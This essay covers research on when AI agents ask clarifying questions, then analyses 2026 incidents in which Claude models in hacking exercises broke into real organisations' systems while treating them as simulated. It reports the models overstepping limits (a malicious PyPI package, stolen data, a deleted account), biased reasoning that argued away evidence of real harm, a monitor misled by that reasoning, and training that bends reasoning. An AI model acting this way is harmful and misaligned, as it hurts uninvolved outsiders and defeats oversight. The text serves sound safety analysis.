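An agent working for someone can often find something out most easily by asking. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They removed information from tasks, then supplied it at set points while the agent worked. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded when the information removed was the task's goal.

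| When the agent learned the goal | Short tasks using software tools | Repairing code |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 86% |
| 50% of the way through | 44% | 67% |
| 90% of the way through | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that learning the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of the work. This is roughly true of the short tasks, but in code repair even a very late answer helped considerably. In a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, timing made no reliable difference. The samples were also small, with about 20 combinations of model and task in each column.

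They then let three models decide whether to ask. Each model worked through 100 sessions in the simulated company with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The two models that asked did so, on average, only about halfway through. Every task had something missing, so the 52% figure alone doesn't support Gulati and colleagues' description of GPT-5.2 as asking too much. Its success rate of only 3%, compared with Claude's 11%, is a better reason for concern, although other differences between the models could explain that gap.

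A model that rarely asks questions can look good or bad depending on the test. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counted needless questions on 156 tasks with clear instructions. Gemini 3 Flash did best of the 11 models, stopping to ask in 2.6% of runs and reaching the goal in 94.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked needlessly in 17.3% of runs and reached the goal in 81.4%. Researchers need to test a model on both clear and unclear instructions to tell whether it asks when it should.

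Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *AM-Bench*. They wrote 48 tasks with complete instructions and made six incomplete versions of each. They tested five models, each with four *harnesses* (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees), for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer by replacing the results of each run in which the agent asked with the same agent's results on the complete instructions. The table leaves out one of the six versions.

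| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Did both | Estimate for both if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Background facts missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

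Agents with one harness asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, while agents with the other three asked in 8.5% to 10.7%. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models, so the tendency to ask may be a property of the whole system, not just the model.

Agents seldom asked about rules. An agent will almost certainly notice that a goal is missing, but it can finish a task without noticing that a rule is. Huang and colleagues don't discuss duty, but they scored agents against the full set of rules, including rules that nobody had told them, which is a fact-relative standard. The agents also failed by an evidence-relative standard if something else they could see, such as the name of a tool, suggested that they needed permission. If nothing did, their ignorance resembles what Peels calls deep ignorance, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the instructions.

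### Training agents to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask when unsure either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for knowing when to ask and for asking useful questions. The first reward depends on whether the model asks when the request is ambiguous and answers when it isn't. The second depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer.

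Trained models can be fairly good at deciding when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both clear and vague instructions, it was right about whether to ask 83.95% of the time, the best result among the methods compared. Training can also reduce the number of questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's performance on software tasks with missing information, asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

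*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a training method that rewards questions for reducing the agent's uncertainty, because models otherwise tend to ask safe, generic ones. This should make questions more informative, but less uncertainty doesn't always lead to a better choice. For example, Jill's 99% accurate test would remove most of her uncertainty but be worth nothing to her.

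Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the value of information to decide whether an agent should ask the user a question, without further training the model. A language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, then simulates the possible replies to each question. The agent asks the best question only if the expected improvement in its choice outweighs the burden on the user. In tests on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, choosing flights and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 combinations of task and burden level.

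This method has the advantage of taking the stakes into account. A rule of asking whenever confidence is below 90% treats a wrong guess about an animal like a wrong diagnosis, whereas Dong and colleagues valued a correct diagnosis ten times as much as a correct guess about an animal. But the method relies on the model's own probabilities, which can be unstable or overconfident, and a model that is certain of a wrong answer will not ask. The method also considers only the value of the next question, so a rescue agent using it would not take the first microphone reading.

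## When an agent takes a real system for a simulation

An agent that is certain of something false sees no reason to check it. In 2026 several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems while treating what they found as part of an exercise. Anthropic at first blamed this mostly on a false belief. Within six weeks it had tested that explanation and withdrawn much of it.

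### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, which test a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The evaluators told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The evaluators also set no limits on where the models could search. The models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human taking part.

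- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install code. It intended the package for the exercise's fictional company, but 15 outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it within the hour. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to solve its exercise, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It attacked this company in four separate runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
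- An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically. It went looking for the target, decided that the internet it had reached was a replica, and broke into another organisation's system. It stopped after recognising a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried eight times during the run to give up, but couldn't end the exercise, and it went on to break into a stranger's machine.

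### Two explanations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covers the first three incidents. It states that the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment* (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend).

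The models had some reason to think they were in a simulation. The evaluators had told them there was no internet access, and people who build such exercises often make them realistic, so a target that looks real may well be part of the exercise. Anthropic also concluded more generally that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on how the model understands its situation.

Even in July, Anthropic didn't excuse everything on these grounds. Mythos 5 had noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then argued itself out of that possibility, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which was in fact the correct year. Anthropic thought the model fell short of ideal behaviour by going to such lengths, "regardless of what it believed about its environment".

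Critics replied that a model's written reasoning is poor evidence of what it believes, and that such a convenient belief looked like a rationalisation. Anthropic conceded much of this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed. It found two faults: *biased reasoning*, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, a willingness to keep working on a narrow task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what it did. It still thought that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly sealed off.

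Anthropic doesn't put the change in terms of duty, but it can be described that way. In its July account, Anthropic defended the models by two standards, treating their belief as both sincere and a fair reading of the evidence. In its September account, it no longer defended the belief as a fair reading and cast doubt on whether it was sincere.

Another case suggests that the evaluators' false statement was not the whole explanation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. As of September, Anthropic had not yet assessed that case.

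### What Mythos 5 stated and what it did

For the September report, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 every tool output from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the record, and asked them to judge whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run itself, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as real only three times, after about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation after 72% of its actions and ignored the question after the other 27%.

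This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The researchers asked the copies directly, whereas the original model had no need to comment on every output. The copies also hadn't read the statement that there was no internet access, which was itself evidence of a simulation. Suppose, using invented figures, that such statements are true 99% of the time and that each sign of a real internet is three times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After one sign, a model should put the chance that the internet is real at about 3%. After five independent signs the chance is 71%, and after ten it is over 99%. A model can therefore be right to dismiss the first sign but badly wrong if it keeps dismissing them after many have appeared. The signs wouldn't be fully independent, since someone who builds an elaborate simulation will make many parts of it realistic at once, but the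 probability should still rise as they accumulate.

Mythos 5's stated view moved the other way. Anthropic interrupted copies of the run at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, the model usually answered that they might. By the time it published, more than 1,300 actions later, it almost never did. The share of such answers later jumped back to about 40% after the software condensed the record of the run to save space, so the model's answers may have depended partly on how much of its own earlier reasoning it could see.

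The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). When it acknowledged some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the acknowledgment in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most, although it had learned nothing new about the target.

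In the most informative test, Anthropic changed only the evidence about whether the systems were real. It rewound the run to two early points, added signs that the systems were either real or fake, and let Mythos 5 continue for several turns while another model supplied the results of its actions. At the second point, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, signs of reality raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the practice environment in about 45% of continuations whichever signs it saw. At the earlier point, when it was still exploring, the added signs also made no clear difference to its actions.

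The researchers then inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan after reading this, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

The last result suggests that the model's beliefs did affect its actions. An agent that goes ahead unless it is nearly certain that its target is real would behave in much the same way, continuing when the target might be real and stopping when told plainly that it is. Such an agent is reckless, but its beliefs still guide it. Mythos 5 may instead have mostly continued whatever it was already doing. When the researchers reminded it to leave alone any system its task didn't name, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since.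 Both explanations may be partly true.

Anthropic examined Mythos 5 with a tool that turns a model's internal activity into plain-language descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. But the tool sometimes makes things up, and Anthropic treats this result as weak support for the idea that the model had unexpressed doubts.

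The other tests have limits too. The rewound runs started partway through an attack, so the model may have been following a pattern already in its context. Question wording affected the model's answers, and other language models graded most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

### Assumed permission and a failed test

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised in its reasoning that it had reached a real website with real users, but assumed the site was part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was accessible from the exercise's network. When Anthropic interrupted the run and questioned the model, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission to access the system 75% of the time. When it was then asked who had given this permission and whether it covered a real company's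 working systems, it conceded every time that it had no permission.

This model's statements about permission did help to explain its actions. In reruns from key moments, it took some action against the real site about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years left the figure almost unchanged, at about 67%. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. So the model was much less likely to act when told that it lacked permission, but it raised the question of permission itself in only 1.5% of reruns.

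After its target disappeared, the unreleased research model reasoned at length and ran tests to find out whether the internet was real. Some results, such as genuine security certificates, suggested that it was real, and others, such as replies that seemed too fast, suggested that it was fake. The model judged that 31% of this evidence indicated a real system and 38% indicated a simulation, and it treated most of the rest as ambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw each item alone judged that 66% indicated a real system. In 75% of Anthropic's replays of this stage, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation.

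In July, Anthropic had presented this run's ending as a good sign, because the model recognised a real company and stopped by itself. But when researchers replayed the run from the same moment for up to ten more actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays, which made the original stop look more like luck. The model always stopped when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never stopped when they replaced the company's name with an invented one.

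A model that rarely stops within ten actions might still stop later. If every ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of leading the model to stop, about half of all runs would stop within 120 actions. If a model that misses its first chance to stop is also likely to miss the next, the attack could last much longer. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

The research model also knew what it ought to do if its target were real, but it did not believe the target was real. Anthropic asked it 300 times whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that the target was real, and it said no 225 times. In 210 of those 225 cases it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

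### The three duties applied

Anthropic's reports don't distinguish fact-relative, belief-relative and evidence-relative duty, so the judgements in this table are an interpretation and not Anthropic's findings. The judgements concern only the attacks on outsiders.

| | Fact-relative duty | Belief-relative duty | Evidence-relative duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Breached | Breached, unless it had practically no doubt | Breached |
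| Opus 4.7 | Breached | Breached, if its answers show its real doubts | Breached |
| Research model | Breached until it stopped | Fulfilled, if it was sure of the replica | Probably breached |

The first column is the simplest, because the systems belonged to people who had not agreed to anything. It also treats the three models alike, although only one of them tried to find out where it was.

Each model thought it was taking part in an exercise, but that does not excuse all of them in the belief-relative column, because a belief-relative duty depends on every possibility an agent takes seriously, not just the one it thinks most likely. Suppose that solving the exercise is worth 1 point, attacking a real outsider is worth −100, and holding back is worth 0. Mythos 5 once stated a 5% chance that the target was real. At that chance, going ahead has an expected value of 0.95 − 5, or −4.05, and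 it is worthwhile only if the chance is below about 1%. On these figures, Mythos 5 ought to have held back even by its own account of its beliefs, just as Prichard's driver ought to slow down even if the road is probably clear.

Opus 4.7 had even less excuse. When Anthropic asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to it. Nobody should attack a system that has a one in four chance of belonging to an uninvolved company. The model seems not to have considered this possibility until someone asked, so one could argue that it had no such doubt at the time. But that defence would let an agent avoid a duty by not thinking, which Prichard's requirement to consider the circumstances was meant to prevent.

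The research model comes closest to meeting Prichard's requirement. It thought about the question for a long time, reached a conclusion, acted on it, and stopped when the conclusion changed. If it was sincere, on Prichard's view it did its duty while breaking into a stranger's system. Its evidence was more mixed than Mythos 5's, but the evidence still left a substantial chance that the internet was real, which made an attack unreasonable.

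The fact-relative standard gives an odd result in testing. Anthropic later put its models through simulated exercises that they could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all these runs the models had concluded that the situation was fake in some way, and they were right, so nobody was hurt. Judged by the facts, the models wronged no outsider. But a policy of attacking whenever the situation seems fake will hurt people when that judgement is wrong, so it is a bad policy even in runs where it does no damage.

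Anthropic is cautious about what these figures show. Its automated tester actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and if the tester gave away that the exercise was artificial, a model's conclusion that it was artificial may have been justified as well as true.

### How training can bend reasoning

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied how a model comes to reason towards a conclusion it already favours. They call this *motivated reasoning*, a term from psychology for playing up the reasons for a desired outcome and playing down the reasons against it. They used reinforcement learning to train separate versions of a small language model to comply with harmful requests or to prefer safe bets, risky bets, immediate rewards or delayed ones. They then gave each version written principles that called for the opposite and asked it to reason through them before answering.

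As training progressed, the models followed the principles less often and argued more strenuously that they were following them. One argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so help bring about change. Models trained to prefer safe bets distorted their principles in much the same way as models trained to prefer risky ones. The cause therefore seems to be a conflict between a model's training and its instructions, whatever the subject.

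Howe and Carroll point out that motivated reasoning can mislead a reader even when a model reports it accurately, because the model was aiming for a particular conclusion from the start. Checking whether Mythos 5 was honest about its reasoning would therefore not show whether the reasoning was good.

Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one model of modest size. All the training encouraged behaviour that the principles later forbade, which is more extreme than a developer's normal training. In the main version, the model also had to state what it thought was the right answer before going through the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer. When they instead told the model to apply the principles rigorously from the start, it complied more often, but in most versions compliance still fell as training continued.

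It is less clear what happened to Claude, and Anthropic found no single cause. It did find examples of biased reasoning in its models' training, such as a model deciding that it could ignore a rule because the tests wouldn't check it. But such examples didn't become more frequent as training went on, so the rewards don't seem to have directly reinforced the habit.

It did find one plausible contributor, which is that many training tasks take place in imitation websites and applications, so a model that assumes its surroundings are fake is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this assumption to justify something reckless, dishonest or destructive, such as paying with a colleague's card. This is another case where the frequencies in training don't match those in use. An agent that has learned from thousands of imitation websites may expect that the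 next one will probably be an imitation too, and nothing in its training will have corrected that expectation.

Training can also reduce the problem. Anthropic had developed tasks that could not be completed legitimately and that rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. Anthropic later took a version of the model from midway through training and continued its training with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which started from the same version, scored about 4.1.

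### Judging an agent by a convenient belief

These findings are a problem for any standard that judges an agent by its beliefs, because someone has to determine what the agent believed. Mythos 5's written reasoning, its answers when asked and its actions support different conclusions about what it believed.

Smolin and Wilder's method for inferring beliefs from behaviour has limited use here, because it requires knowing how much each outcome matters to the model, and nobody knows how much weight Mythos 5 gave to harming outsiders. If the model goes ahead, it may think the target is almost certainly fake, or it may think the target could well be real but give little weight to the harm. It might have fulfilled its belief-relative duty in the first case and flagrantly breached it in the second, but its behaviour throughout the run would be the same. Only tests that change the evidence can begin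 to distinguish the two cases.

Even if researchers could read beliefs perfectly, there would still be a problem with beliefs that an agent formed because they suited its task. Suppose interpretability tools established beyond doubt that Mythos 5 sincerely believed PyPI was an imitation by the time it published the package. Under a simple belief-relative standard, there would be nothing wrong with publishing it, and an agent would breach fewer duties the better it was at convincing itself.

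Prichard could reply that someone who reasons towards a fixed conclusion hasn't considered the circumstances as fully as he can. This reply would apply to Mythos 5, which never tested its surroundings systematically. It is weaker in the case of the research model, which ran many tests and misread them. If "as fully as he can" rules out misreading the evidence, Prichard's standard becomes largely evidence-relative.

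One could instead trace the fault to an earlier moment, as people do with culpable ignorance. When Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it would usually have admitted, if asked, that the plan might cause real harm. On this view, its later certainty that the system was a simulation doesn't excuse it, just as ignorance doesn't excuse a gym user who threw away the instructions. But biased reasoning often has no single moment of fault, because it can consist of hundreds of small misreadings that each look forgivable alone.

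The same problem affects the software developers use to supervise models. Anthropic ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through one of its monitors, which used another large Claude model to look for sabotage and severe recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. When it could read the reasoning, the monitor was in practice applying something like a belief-relative standard.

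Howe and Carroll found the same effect with a small monitor. The monitor correctly rejected some answers when it couldn't see the reasoning, but approved them after reading it. A more capable model almost eliminated the effect, making at most two errors in about 60 cases. Anthropic's result suggests that a more capable monitor isn't a dependable remedy, though the two tests were very different and the reasoning in the real incident was far longer.

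An evidence-relative standard avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on whether Mythos 5 believed its own arguments. Anthropic's separate copies of the model offer a rough way to apply the standard, since they show how the same model assesses the evidence when it has no task to finish. But someone still has to decide how much weight the agent should have given the evaluators' false assurance, and which tests a careful agent would have run.

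### Acting when a situation may be real

Anthropic's reports concern its own models, and Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. In October it published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but that review is separate, fairly brief, and based only on an internal Anthropic report from August.

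According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts who investigate serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This matters for questions about belief because a transcript contains what Mythos 5 stated, but investigators have to run the model again to find out whether different evidence would have changed its actions.

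The incidents have already led to some practical guidance, mostly for people who test models. Anthropic now asks its partners to state which systems and actions are within the limits of an exercise, and to phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a factual claim, so a model that finds a working connection has to decide whether the claim is wrong or the connection is fake. The instruction applies in either case, so the model can follow it without deciding which is true.

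Under the guidance, testers should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because models that can't complete a task tend to look for other ways to do it. Letting them quit also seems to help. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, the model ended it within four turns of losing its target in every replay. When the model got the same option later, while working out whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

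Instructions alone aren't enough, because Mythos 5 quickly strayed from the reminder about its limits. Anthropic therefore also asks for monitoring that can stop a run in progress and for sealed environments that testers check beforehand.

Anthropic objects to models reasoning from "this is a simulation" to "aggressive actions are acceptable", even when they are in a simulation, because they may not be able to tell reliably. Taken literally, this objection would rule out capture-the-flag exercises, which test whether a model can attack a practice machine. A narrower rule would permit these exercises by letting the model attack the machines its instructions name and having it treat everything else as real, however artificial it looks. Mythos 5 could have followed this rule without deciding whether the internet was real, but Opus 4.7 would still have needed to know which of two companies with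 nearly identical names its instructions meant.
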